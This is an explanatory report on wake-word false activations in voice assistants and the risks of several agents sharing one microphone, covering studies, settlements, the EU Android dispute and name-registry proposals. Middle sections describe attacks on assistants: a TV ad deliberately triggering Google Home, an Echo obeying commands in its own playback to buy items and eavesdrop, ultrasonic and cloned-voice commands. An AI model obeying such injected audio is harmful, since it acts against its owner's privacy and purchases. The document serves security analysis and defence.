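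| Wake word | Accidental activations in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per accidental activation | Activations by the real wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 | 0 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3.1 | 6 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3.9 | 43 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 4.7 | 67 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 | 9 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 13.6 | 0 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 34.7 | 2 |

At these rates, a television that is on for four hours a day would accidentally wake an Alexa speaker about nine times a week and a Siri speaker a little less than once. These estimates are rough because the counts combine two plays of each recording.

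Better sound matching can't solve the problem shown in the last column, where the smart speaker recognised the word correctly but nobody was talking to it. "Amazon" came up 62 times in news programmes, 49 times about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest.

Ordinary conversation may cause fewer accidental activations than television. One of the 13 sets contained 24 hours of recordings from real dinner parties, in which "Alexa" and "Hey Siri" each produced one activation, Google's wake words seven, and "Amazon" ten. The guests spoke less than the people in the other recordings, which probably explains part of the difference. Six hours of noise without speech or music activated none of the smart speakers, although a ringing phone and a car horn in two of the television shows set some off.

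### A second study ranked the wake words differently

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix shows to smart speakers running the same four English-language assistants. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where they had no Cortana speaker. They used a camera to detect when the speakers lit up, and compared the results with network traffic and, where available, the companies' activity logs.

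In the American laboratory, the Cortana speaker activated by mistake at 54 different moments, an older Echo Dot set to "Echo" at 53 and Apple's HomePod at 51. Each averaged about one mistaken activation every two and a half hours. The study's most quoted figure, 0.95 activations an hour, is the older Echo Dot's rate during the show that activated it most often. Dubois and colleagues replaced their preliminary findings in July 2020 after improving their analysis, so press reports from before then may contain outdated numbers.

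Both studies found that Cortana woke by mistake most often, but their other results differed. Schönherr and colleagues found that the HomePod was the most reliable of the English-language speakers, with one accidental activation every 35 hours. Of Amazon's four wake words, "Echo" caused the fewest mistakes in their tests, but in Dubois and colleagues' American tests it was one of the worst and "Alexa" was one of the best.

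Different counting rules probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation as a mistake unless the exact wake word appeared in the subtitles, so "Siri" without "Hey" counted. They also included activations that happened only once, while Schönherr and colleagues apparently kept only those that recurred at least once in ten replays. Siri's mistakes recurred less reliably than Amazon's or Google's, so this rule may have removed more of them. The teams also used different shows and software versions. The results show that accidental activation was common in 2019 and 2020, but they are a poor guide to which wake word is best, and all four companies have changed their software since.

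### Why the same sound doesn't always work

Most accidental activations in Dubois and colleagues' study occurred in less than a quarter of the runs, even though every run used the same audio. When a sound scores close to the detector's threshold, small differences between runs can determine whether it triggers the detector. If the threshold were 60, for example, a line of dialogue might score 61 on one play and 59 on the next.

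These differences have several possible causes. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a microphone adds a little random noise each time. The detector also divides sound into short slices, which may start at slightly different points in a word each time it is played. A company can also change its detector between runs. Dubois and colleagues found that many sounds that had activated the Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so in February 2020. They suspected that Amazon's system was adapting to the audio it received, but could not confirm this from outside the company.

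Some sounds activate voice assistants much more reliably than others. About three quarters of the accidental triggers that Schönherr and colleagues found for Amazon and Google speakers activated the device in at least four of ten replays. These sounds are more useful to an attacker than one that works once by chance.

The speaker's voice also matters. Schönherr and colleagues used synthetic voices to find phrases that sounded enough like Amazon's wake words to wake an Echo. Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, then asked volunteers to record 89 of these phrases and played the recordings to an Echo Dot. Only 150 of the 5,251 recordings (2.87%) woke it, but 54 of the 76 volunteers made at least one that did.

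Siegert found no clear connection between waking the device and speaking speed, recording quality, age or sex, but recordings with more varied pitch were more likely to wake it. Most of the volunteers were not native English speakers, and they read isolated phrases, so the percentage may differ in normal conversation. The percentage still suggests that a phrase that fools the detector in one voice usually fails in another. People chatting in a kitchen would have to produce both the phrase and the intonation by chance, whereas someone preparing a recording can choose them.

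### What makes a wake word easy to confuse

A good wake word sounds unlike everyday words. Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices to see which ones woke the speakers. They excluded triggers that bore little resemblance to the wake word. Of the remaining words, 75 woke the "Computer" speaker and 52 woke the "Alexa" speaker, compared with seven for "Hey Siri" and three for Google's two phrases.

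The team recommends two-word wake phrases, because adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort and makes an accidental match less likely. However, length alone does not prevent accidental matches. "Hey Cortana" had 38 confusable words, while the much shorter "Echo" had 23.

A wake word can also work well in one language and badly in another. The German for "on Sunday", *am Sonntag*, sounds enough like "Amazon" to wake a smart speaker, and German weather forecasts use it often. "Computer" caused one accidental activation in 24 hours of German-dubbed *Modern Family* episodes and nine in the same episodes in English. Dubois and colleagues noticed that Spanish dialogue and unclear speech often woke speakers set to English.

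Companies also choose wake words for reasons unrelated to recognition. Apple's assistant was already called Siri when the company added a wake word, and "Computer" comes from *Star Trek*. Amazon chose "Alexa" partly because it thought the word sounded distinctive, but the speaker using that word still activated by mistake every three hours in Schönherr and colleagues' test.

### What the second check catches

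After an Echo detects its wake word, a stronger recogniser on Amazon's servers checks the recording. Apple, Google and Microsoft used similar checks when Schönherr and colleagues studied accidental activations. The team used how long each speaker's light stayed on to estimate how many of these activations passed the checks. About half did for most wake words, but Microsoft's much stricter check passed only 8 of the 197 Cortana activations the team examined. Microsoft may have made the speaker easy to wake and relied on its servers to reject the mistakes.

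The server check prevents an unwanted reply, but by then the smart speaker has already sent some audio to the company. Schönherr and colleagues found that an Echo uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio even when the server rejected the trigger. When the server also accepted the false trigger, the upload could last ten seconds or more, long enough to include part of a private conversation.

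Such recordings have led to two settlements in the United States. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded private conversations without anyone saying "Hey Siri". A judge gave final approval in October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, by Lowey, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case, in which users said they had received advertisements based on accidental recordings (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the date of the final approval hearing. The settlements do not show how often either assistant woke by mistake.

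*Not All Speech Is Intent*, a September 2026 paper by Samsung engineers, suggests that accidental activations are still hard to recognise once they have passed the earlier checks. The paper uses 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant, including 1,309 that people had labelled as unintended. Because that proportion depends on how the team assembled the data, it does not measure how often the assistant wakes by mistake.

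The engineers' system uses a language model to judge whether the user meant to call the assistant. It also learns from what users do next. If a user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the activation was probably a mistake. Repeating a request suggests that the assistant wrongly ignored it the first time. The table shows the results with and without this learning. The threshold is how confident the system had to be that an activation was unintended before blocking it.

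| Threshold | Unintended activations accepted, without learning | Unintended activations accepted, with learning | Genuine requests blocked, without learning | Genuine requests blocked, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44.7% | 56.8% | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 74.6% | 59.3% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 97.2% | 82.1% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

*Genuine requests here are those with background noise, unclear pronunciation or another problem.*

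At the middle threshold, learning reduced both kinds of error, but the system still accepted 59% of the unintended activations. At the lowest threshold, learning made the system accept more unintended activations but block far fewer genuine requests. The results may slightly overstate the system's performance, because the test data included some of the interactions it had learned from. A user's silence after a reply could also mean either that the reply was unwanted or that it answered the question.

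The dispute over Android in the EU is partly about who should run such checks. In its May 2026 response to the draft measures, Apple objected that they would leave app developers to decide whether a wake-up was valid. Apple has an interest in the outcome because it fears similar rules for the iPhone. Android currently does not let user-installed apps supply this check. If that changed, the number of accidental activations on a phone with several agents would depend partly on how carefully each developer built its check.

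### The advertisement that woke Google Home

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television commercial designed to make viewers' devices continue the advertisement. An actor said there was too little time to explain what was in a Whopper, then asked Google to explain it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, phones and smart speakers around the country responded by reading out the ingredients from Wikipedia. Google was not involved in the campaign.

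Burger King could not control the answer to its question because anyone can edit Wikipedia, and pranksters soon changed the article. PYMNTS's *Google Home Activated By Burger King Ad* reports that some owners heard a list of ingredients that included rat and toenail clippings.

Google stopped its speakers from answering Burger King's Whopper ad less than three hours after the ad debuted, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. The speakers still lit up when the ad played but no longer answered, as IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* describes. So the wake word detector still reacted, and Google had blocked the request at a later stage. A person who asked the same question still got an answer, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates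 Google Home and Assistant* (2017).

The Verge inferred that Google had blocked the sound of the advertisement itself. This technique, called acoustic fingerprinting, compares incoming audio with compact descriptions of known recordings, and Amazon uses it too. Schönherr and colleagues found that a first-generation Echo stored 50 fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own commercials, and received about 40 new ones each week. Amazon's servers held a larger collection and could also detect a live broadcast that was not in it, because many devices would send the same sound at once.

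Fingerprinting suits mass broadcasts because the company can obtain the recording or see thousands of devices react together. It gives little protection against a new video that one person plays at home, or a sound made for a single device. Schönherr and colleagues also found that an Echo sometimes reported a match with a commercial that was not in its database, though they give no error rate. Fingerprinting can also take effect too late. The three-hour delay in the Google case was acceptable for a question about a hamburger, but a command to unlock a door would already have worked.

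### When an Echo commands itself

A smart speaker's microphone is in the same case as its loudspeaker, so it can pick up anything the device plays. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo would act on spoken commands in audio it was playing, and that it carried them out correctly in up to 99% of attempts. The researchers used such commands to control household appliances, buy items, change calendar entries and eavesdrop on the owner.

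As in some NUIT attacks, the sound came from the device itself. A device has an exact digital copy of whatever it is playing, so it could, in principle, compare that copy with the microphone signal and ignore any command that appears in both. It has no such copy of sound from a television or another speaker. On a device with several agents, the comparison would need to cover every agent's spoken replies, in case one agent's reply wakes another agent.

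### Checking who or what is speaking

A device that recognised its owner's voice could ignore actors, advertisements and its own loudspeaker, but makers of smart speakers usually want guests to use them too. Schönherr and colleagues explain that voice profiles on these speakers personalise answers and do not decide whether the speaker wakes. The companies do not intend the profiles as a security measure.

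Stricter checks also reject some of the owner's requests. The 2026 system that compares the voice in the command with the voice in the wake word has a 9% error rate, so a household that makes 20 requests a day would have nearly two of them wrongly refused. That system would also probably have accepted the Burger King advertisement, because the same actor spoke the wake word and the question. Rejecting him would have required comparing his voice with an enrolled owner's.

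Voice cloning makes even that comparison less reliable. An attacker who replays a recording of the owner is limited to the words in it, but cloning software lets the attacker use that recording to generate any command in a similar voice. A check that measures only how closely two voices match does not separately test whether the second voice is synthetic.

A test for live speech looks for signs that a sound came from a person and not a loudspeaker. A perfect test would have stopped the Burger King advertisement, the Echo's commands to itself and every accidental activation in the two television studies, because all of them came from a loudspeaker. It would also stop even an accurate cloned voice if the attacker played it through a loudspeaker. Real tests are far from perfect, and PhantomSound succeeded against three of them. No such test can help when the unintended speech comes from people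 in the room.

For those cases, the device needs evidence that someone is addressing it. Schönherr and colleagues describe an experimental system that responds only when the user faces the speaker or talks at a certain volume. The system should prevent many accidental activations, but it detects where the user is looking with a depth camera, and participants worried about having a camera in the speaker.

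An assistant that asks the user to confirm a request doesn't have to identify the voice. A spoken question such as "Do you want to place this order?" should stop most accidental purchases, because television dialogue is unlikely to include the right answer at the right moment. Spoken confirmation is weaker against a deliberate attack, since a source that can speak the command can also say "yes". A tap on a screen is harder to fake with sound, and users lose hands-free control only for requests that need a tap. Many smart speakers have no screen, but the owner's phone could show the request instead.

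## What changes when several agents share the microphone?

A device with several agents has more phrases that can wake it by mistake, and it can send a request to the wrong agent. Nobody seems to have published measurements of either effect with two or more agents active on one device. Schönherr and colleagues tested speakers that each ran only one agent. Companies may have run private tests. In *Sensory Inc. v. Google LLC*, an American lawsuit, the wake-word supplier Sensory claims its product "solved complicated technological problems" in running several assistants on one device, but it gives no error rate.

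The answer therefore has to come from measurements of single agents, design documents and inference.

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| More phrases can wake something | Measured on separate speakers; the total for a shared device is inferred |
| One agent wakes on another's wake word or speech | Design documents treat it as a risk; its frequency is unknown |
| Audio goes to the wrong agent | A design document has a rule against it; how the rule could fail is inferred |
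| One sound reaches every detector | Design documents describe shared audio processing; the effect on several agents is inferred |
| Harm depends on which agent responds | The EU decision allows unequal permissions; the harm is inferred |
| Responsibility becomes unclear | Inferred |

### Adding up the mistakes

Each agent adds its own accidental activations. Suppose, with invented rates, that agent A wakes by mistake 0.2 times a day on average, agent B 0.3 times and agent C 0.5 times. A device that runs all three would average 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 accidental activation a day.

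In 312 hours of audio, Schönherr and colleagues counted 100 accidental activations for "Alexa" and 23 for Google's wake words. By the same sum, a speaker that ran both agents, like the JBL models, would have had about 123, or one every 2.5 hours. Adding Google to an Alexa speaker would raise the total by 23%, but adding Alexa to a Google speaker would make it more than five times as high. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how often a device will wake by mistake. This estimate also assumes that the JBL's detectors behave like those in Amazon's and Google's own speakers in 2020.

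Averages add up in this way even if the same sounds tend to wake several agents, though correlation between the detectors affects how the activations are grouped. The table compares two extremes over ten days, using the invented rates.

| Over ten days | No sound wakes more than one agent | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of A, B and C | 2, 3 and 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Total activations | 10 | 10 |
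| Separate sounds that wake something | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, two sounds wake all three agents, one wakes B and C, and two wake only C. If the sounds come at random times, the household has a 61% chance of a day without an accidental activation, compared with 37% when there is no overlap. But when a sound wakes the device, the device may send a recording to three companies at once.

An arbitrator, the software that decides which agent receives the audio, helps more when the same sounds activate several agents. If it lets only one agent respond to each sound, it cuts ten activations to five when the overlap is greatest and prevents none when there is no overlap.

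Everyday sounds probably rarely wake several agents at once, because wake words such as "Alexa" and "Hey Google" have few sounds in common. Dubois and colleagues found that almost every television show woke several of their speakers, and that shows with more dialogue caused more activations. However, a different show caused the most activations for each wake word. More dialogue seems to raise every agent's activation rate, but different phrases set off each agent. These results don't show how often two speakers woke at the same moment.

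More detectors can reduce mistakes when they all listen for the same word. *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-device Speech Processing* (2022) suggests that several devices in a room could reduce both false acceptances and missed calls. If only one of three devices detects "Alexa", that device may well be wrong. Agents with different wake words can't check one another this way, because agent B's detector is supposed to stay silent when somebody calls agent A.

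### When one agent's name wakes another

The sum does not include cross-activation, in which an agent wakes on a phrase meant for another agent or on another agent's speech. Amazon's *Customer Choice and Agent Invocation* advises companies to choose distinct wake words, partly to reduce the chance "that a device will mistake one wake word for another". If customers can choose among several wake words for an agent, the company also has to consider the alternative wake words that other agents offer.

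Better detectors can solve only part of this problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) models how much words overlap in sound and finds that greater overlap leads to more errors even with an ideal detector.

Another agent's wake word also causes more trouble than an equally similar-sounding ordinary word, because people say it often and usually want the device to hear it. Suppose a household calls agent B 20 times a day and agent A's detector wrongly responds to 1% of those calls. That adds 0.2 false activations a day, which would double A's rate in the earlier example. Tests that use television shows would mostly miss this effect, because characters rarely say the agents' wake words.

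Adding "Hey" to a wake word would still help a shared device separate a call from conversation. But if every agent's phrase began with "Hey", the detectors would have to tell the agents apart by the rest of the phrase.

The other form of cross-activation starts with an agent's voice. Researchers have shown that an Echo can obey commands in audio it is playing, but they tested only one agent. On a shared device, an agent could say another agent's wake word while answering a question about that agent. The second agent might then treat the rest of the answer as a request and reply aloud.

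### What an arbitrator can and can't fix

Several companies' designs include arbitrators. *Activation management for multiple voice assistants*, a Microsoft patent by Brush, Endres and colleagues (2021), describes one for a system that detects any of several keywords, each linked to a different assistant. Amazon's *Baseline Guidance Summary*, written for the Voice Interoperability Initiative, gives more practical detail. Four of its rules directly address which agent may wake and which receives the audio.

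| Rule | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| While one agent is streaming a request, the device detects no other wake word | "Agent 1, tell me about Agent 2" could wake both agents | If the first agent woke by mistake, nobody can call another until it stops streaming |
| No agent can wake another by speaking its wake word | Agents could set each other off | Videos, music and other devices may also contain the wake word |
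| The device sends a recording only to the agent whose wake word the person used | A company could receive requests meant for its rivals | The device may have identified the wrong wake word |
| People can interrupt a speaking agent with another agent's wake word | They would otherwise have to wait for the first agent to finish | A television could interrupt in the same way |

Under the first rule, a mistaken activation could stop the owner of a shared device from calling any other agent until the activation ended. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, mistaken activations went on for 20 to 43 seconds on the two speakers where they lasted longest.

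The rule also applies only once streaming has begun. Two detectors might respond to the same sound before either agent starts to stream, and Amazon gives no rule for choosing between them. The arbitrator could not reliably pick the better match by comparing scores, because different companies' detectors may use different scales, so an 80 from one could indicate a better match than a 90 from another.

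The second and fourth rules are hard to satisfy together. A device could stop agents from waking each other by turning off wake-word detection whenever one of them speaks, but then people couldn't interrupt. So it has to keep listening while ignoring wake words in the agent's speech. It can do this by subtracting its digital copy of the reply from the microphone signal, but loud playback and echoes from the room can leave some of the reply in the signal.

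The routing rule depends on something the device can't observe. Amazon wants recordings to go only to the agent that the customer "intends to invoke", which it defines as the agent whose wake word the customer uses. The device registers only which detector responded. If A's detector responds to B's wake word, the device will send the request to A with no sign that it has broken the rule. A further check on A's servers may catch the mistake, but A's company will already have some of the recording. The check would establish only that the person hadn't called A, so they would probably have to repeat the request to B. If a television woke the agent, the recording had no intended recipient.

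Agents also share some controls, such as stopping a timer. According to Amazon's *Human Interface Design*, this may require the device to tell one agent about another's activity. Amazon wants the device to tell an agent that is asked to stop a timer only that there is one it can stop, and not how long it ran or which agent set it. This protects privacy, but it also means that an agent that wakes by mistake and mishears something as "stop" could silence a timer that another agent set.

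All of these rules are recommendations. There seems to be no public test of how closely the JBL speakers or any other product follows them.

### One microphone in front of every detector

An ultrasonic command becomes speech-like inside the microphone, so on a shared device it reaches every agent that is listening. A defence at the microphone, such as a filter over it, would protect all of them.

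The agents may share some of the software too. Elkhatib and Benyassine's patent, *Low-power multi-voice assistants voice activation*, describes a single device that listens for several assistants' wake phrases and can continuously check whether anyone is speaking. If all the agents depended on that check, none would respond when it missed a quiet voice, but each wake-word detector could still reject a noise that the check mistook for speech. The patent doesn't show that any product uses this design.

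A sound that reaches every detector won't necessarily wake every agent. A recording of "Alexa" should wake only Alexa, and an altered sound made for one company's model often fails on another's. The main effect of sharing a microphone is probably that each stray or hostile sound is more likely to wake at least one agent.

Sharing a microphone can also make an agent perform worse. In its analysis of the draft EU measures, Wolters Kluwer cites research showing that apps using a microphone at the same time compete for the device's resources. This can particularly affect apps that the system does not treat as the main recipient of the audio. Such an agent might receive sound late or with gaps, which could make it miss calls.

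### Why it matters which agent wakes

The harm from an accidental activation depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In the earlier example, C wakes by mistake most often. Suppose C can only answer general questions, while A can send messages and buy things. Removing C would halve the number of accidental activations but hardly reduce the risk of an unwanted purchase. Removing A would eliminate that risk, although it would prevent only one accidental activation in five.

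A rough formula for the expected harm per day is:

expected harm = sum over all agents of (activations per day × average harm per activation)

If an activation of C does 1 unit of harm on average and an activation of A does 20, C contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units a day and A contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, which would also depend on each agent's safeguards. In Samsung's November test software, for example, Perplexity answers an automated routine immediately, but Gemini needs a tap before it proceeds with the same kind of routine.

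The EU decision could make such differences common on Android phones, because an agent may need certification to act inside other apps but not to listen for a wake word. If a request meant for a certified agent went to an uncertified one, the main harm would probably be to privacy. A mistake in the other direction could also cause an unwanted action.

The formula is less useful against a deliberate attacker, who can choose which agent to target. To prevent an unwanted purchase, every agent that can buy things has to resist the attack. Adding a well-protected agent does not protect a weaker one with the same permission.

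Amazon advises that one agent should summon another without passing on any data. This should help, because a command that fools a less capable agent can't then reach a more powerful one through it. Designers would remove this protection if they let agents forward whole requests to save people from repeating themselves.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

When a device has only one agent, it is usually clear which company to hold responsible. The settlement notice in the Google Assistant Privacy Litigation covers people who bought a Google-made device, and people whom Google Assistant recorded after a false acceptance, between May 2016 and March 2026. Google denies wrongdoing, but there was no doubt that it ran the assistant and received the recordings.

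On a shared device, several companies could contribute to the same mistake. One might supply the wake-word detector, as Sensory does, while the phone's manufacturer runs the arbitrator and a third company receives the recording. If a request for agent B goes to agent A, A's company could blame the arbitrator, and the manufacturer could blame the detector. Existing law may be able to resolve such disputes, but the owner might need records from all three companies to find out what happened.

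### The dispute over Android

The European Commission's order that Android let several agents detect wake words at once has made these risks part of a commercial dispute. In May 2026, Apple told the Commission that its April draft created three risks:

- An app could misuse its access to collect background speech.
- Outsiders could interfere with people's use of a voice agent or trigger it themselves, as Burger King did.
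- People could activate an app by accident and give it recordings they never meant to share.

Apple argued that letting any app listen concurrently, combined with user-chosen wake words, would "by definition greatly expand these risks".

When the Commission announced the final decision in July, Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. The company argues that phone makers already help to vet AI assistants, and warns that the decision would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that vetting.

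Nibeaudeau, who develops the Android app for the Open Home Foundation's Home Assistant, replied that the decision already includes the necessary safeguards. Google can still require users' consent, show when the microphone is in use and let people revoke an agent's access. The check that confirms a wake word must also run in an isolated process, as Google's already does. Home Assistant currently needs full access to the microphone to listen for its wake word, so its users should be better protected under the new system.

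Google's warning that data would be exposed "without user knowledge or consent" refers to search data, which is the subject of a separate decision. Nibeaudeau presents it as a warning about the Android decision. Sood (2026) reports in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that Google's warning of "irreversible harm" is also about people's search queries. Google's main public argument against the Android decision is the narrower one about permissions and vetting.

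Each party has an interest in the outcome. Apple acknowledges that the measures have no legal effect on it, but strongly opposes similar ones for the iPhone. Google would have to give Gemini's rivals features it has largely reserved for Gemini. It is also defending its dealings with phone makers in the Sensory lawsuit. MLex's *Google must face Sensory's US antitrust claims over voice assistants, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Sensory pursue claims that Google's distribution agreements illegally shut out competitors, but dismissed the claims for many of the markets Sensory had listed. The Open Home Foundation makes a rival assistant. The European Commission is defending its own work when it promises "robust safeguards".

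### Do the arguments fit the final decision?

Isolation is most relevant to the first risk Apple named, that an app will secretly collect speech. It should stop the app from receiving audio before the check confirms the wake word. But Nibeaudeau says developers will be able to run that check themselves, and a dishonest developer could write one that accepts almost any sound. Isolation would then offer little protection unless somebody else inspected the check. The European Commission's summary of the safeguards doesn't mention isolation or revoking access, so the source for both details is Nibeaudeau.

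A dishonest app may not need a wake word, because the decision separately gives agents access to a continuous stream from the microphone, under the same consent conditions as Google's own services. Apple cites a 2016 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission to Android developers about code in ordinary apps that listened for inaudible signals in television advertisements. The warning supports Apple's worry about dishonest developers, but it also shows that the problem is much older than shared wake-word detection.

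Vetting is therefore the strongest part of Apple's and Google's case. The final decision only partly addresses their concern, because wake words and the microphone stream need no certification. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google's power to suspend a certified agent covers only the features that require certification. So an agent caught misusing recordings might lose the ability to send messages but keep its wake word, unless Google could justify a separate measure to protect Android's integrity.

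Neither side has a good answer to the second risk. Someone who lets an agent listen has not agreed to every sound that might wake it, and revoking access helps only after something has gone wrong. Even if the wake-word check runs in an isolated process and works as intended, it will accept a sound that is close enough to the wake word. But vetting other companies' apps would not have stopped Burger King's advertisement either, because it woke Google's own assistant.

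The sum of activation rates partly supports Apple on the third risk. More active agents should mean more accidental activations, but the size of the increase depends on which agents the owner adds. Apple cites accidental activations that Schönherr and colleagues counted on speakers that each ran one agent. Those counts show that the basic problem is real, but they don't measure the effect of concurrent listening. Consent helps because people can keep the number of listening agents small, and the phone's audio chip also limits that number.

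Apple proposes putting a trusted agent in the operating system between the assistants and the user's data. The assistants would send it actions to carry out, and it would block harmful ones. This could reduce the damage from a mistaken activation, but on Android it would probably give Google control over requests from Gemini's competitors.

An arbitrator raises the same conflict of interest. The European Commission has not specified the technical design, so Google will presumably decide what happens when two agents respond to one sound. A rule that usually favoured Gemini would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to give rivals equally effective access, but users might mistake the bias for ordinary recognition errors. Independent researchers could test for this bias by playing the same ambiguous recordings many times to a phone with several agents and counting how often each one responds.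 The same test would produce the first public figures on cross-activation.

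## Would registering names and checking for sound-alikes prevent confusion?

Registering names and checking for sound-alikes would prevent some confusion. Software can catch many confusable names before anyone uses them, most easily on a single device, which has only a few wake words to compare. A worldwide register of spoken names would be much harder to run. People have proposed one for years, but none seems to exist for voice agents. Neither measure stops an attacker who plays the correct wake word.

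Proposals for registering names often combine three separate tasks:

- allocation, which decides who may hold a name
- a collision check, which measures whether two names are likely to be confused
- authentication, which proves that the agent a user reaches is the one that holds the name

A system can register names, authenticate apps or check for sound-alikes well without doing the other two. For example, a register that only refuses identical spellings would let a squatter register "Capital Won". Authentication would correctly confirm that the app came from the developer who holds that name, but that wouldn't help customers of the real bank, Capital One. Only a check for sound-alikes would catch the problem.

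### Plans for a register of spoken names

The idea of registering spoken names is older than smart speakers. Boulton (2001) reports in *VeriSign Eschews Keypads for Voice Registry Service* that VeriSign, which ran a large registry of internet domain names, had begun taking applications from businesses for a Global Voice Registry. A caller would say a company's name, and software would match the pronunciation against VeriSign's database. Before the call went through, the caller would hear a confirmation naming the business, so they could notice a mistake.

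Later proposals took the domain name system (DNS) as their model. The DNS lets only one party hold each internet name, such as example.com, and translates the name into the address of a computer. *The MIT Voice Name System* (Subirana and Levinson, 2022) proposes a similar system for reserving wake words across devices. Users could ask a speaker to switch to another company's agent by name, much as they type a new address into a browser. One or more organisations, such as the barcode standards body GS1, would hold copies of the central list.

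The MIT team built only parts of this. In its tests, people talked to a light switch, made shopping lists for different grocers through a phone app and a website, and reviewed flash cards. These prototypes show that software can route requests between named services, but a public register would also have to keep thousands of competing names distinct.

Subirana and Levinson trace the origins of the Open Voice Network, an industry association under the Linux Foundation, to research in the same MIT laboratory. In May 2020 the network listed a name registry modelled on the DNS among its plans, but said it would rather recommend standards to existing bodies than become a standards body itself (Open Voice Network, 2020). That August its representative Jon Stine wrote that the network was "beginning to explore" a Voice Registry System and had agreed to form a work group (Stine, 2020).

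Speech Technology's *Businesses' Voice Assistants Are Coming to a Smart Speaker Near You*, written by an adviser to the network, explains how the system would work. Once a business had registered a name for its agent, nobody else could register it. If a spoken name was ambiguous, the system would use local information or ask the customer. The article gives the example of Cisco, which makes communications hardware, and Sysco, which supplies restaurants. Their names sound the same, so a spoken question would have to describe the businesses rather than just name them.

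That article said no global registry existed yet. A later piece by the same adviser, *An Open Letter to Voice Agent Platform Developers* in Speech Technology, still described the Voice Registry System as forthcoming. By 2024 the group's published work had a different emphasis. *Conversational AI Multi-Agent Interoperability* (Gosmar, Dahl and Coin, 2024) describes the group's architecture for getting agents from different makers to work together. There is no sign that the Voice Registry System ever opened to the public.

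### Registers that verify machines

Two newer projects register AI agents so that other software can find them and check who runs them. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory in which each agent has a written name made up of its protocol, identifier, capability, provider and version. A registration authority checks the applicant, and a certificate authority issues a digital certificate. A program that looks up the name can use the certificate to verify that it has reached the registered agent.

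The revised design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent to an internet domain and checks that the applicant controls it. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service, with supportive statements from companies including GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Salesforce. As of April, the technical document was still Courtney and colleagues' own draft, not an agreed internet standard.

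The other project, DNS-AID, publishes agents' details in the existing domain name system. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in May without a central registry. The draft *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program that knows an agent's full name can find its address, protocol and capabilities with a single query. If the domain's owner has signed the records cryptographically, the program can also verify that the records came from whoever controls the domain. That version of the draft was due to expire on 28 November 2026 unless replaced.

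Neither Huang and colleagues' paper nor Mozley and colleagues' draft considers how a name sounds. Huang and colleagues discuss squatting as a problem of keeping written names unique, and they propose managed registration, possibly under a body like ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names.

A name register makes sense for programs that exchange text, but a voice agent has to turn speech into text before it can look anything up. The names of the supermarket chain Coles and the department store Kohl's sound identical. If a recogniser writes "Kohls" when the user meant "Coles", the agent will look up Kohl's and the check will pass, even though it is the wrong company.

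Tying agents to domains does not remove the problem, because domains can sound alike too. *Sound-skwatter* (2023) used AI to generate sound-alikes of existing domain names, including across languages, and then checked which were already registered.

Authentication also can't show that an agent is trustworthy, whether the system uses text or speech. Mozley and colleagues warn that authentic records "may point at a malicious or compromised agent", so users still need another reason to trust the agent, such as its reputation or their company's policy.

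### How a collision check works

A collision check can work like the scanner Zhang and colleagues used to search for confusable app names. The scanner starts with the spelling of the names and produces a number.

The scanner first turns each name into speech sounds. "Coles" and "Kohls" both become the same four sounds, roughly *k*, a long *o*, *l* and *z*. The researchers took most pronunciations from a dictionary of about 134,000 words. Of the 9,120 different words in app names, 1,564 (17%) were missing from the dictionary, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict their pronunciations.

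The software then counts the fewest sounds it would have to swap, add or remove to turn one name into the other. This count, called the edit distance, is zero for "Coles" and "Kohls", which sound the same, and one for "Coles" and "goals", which differ only in their opening sound.

A simple count treats every difference as equally noticeable, so the scanner gives each change a cost. The costs come from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations of the same word, such as the two ways of saying "either". Sounds that often replace each other without changing the word are cheap to swap:

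cost of a swap = 1 − (times the two sounds replace each other ÷ total occurrences of both sounds)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one vowel occurs 600 times, another occurs 400 times, and they replace each other 300 times. Swapping them adds 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7 to the phonetic distance between two names. If two consonants also occur 1,000 times in total but replace each other only 20 times, swapping them adds 0.98. Two names that differ only in those vowels therefore count as more alike than two that differ only in those consonants.

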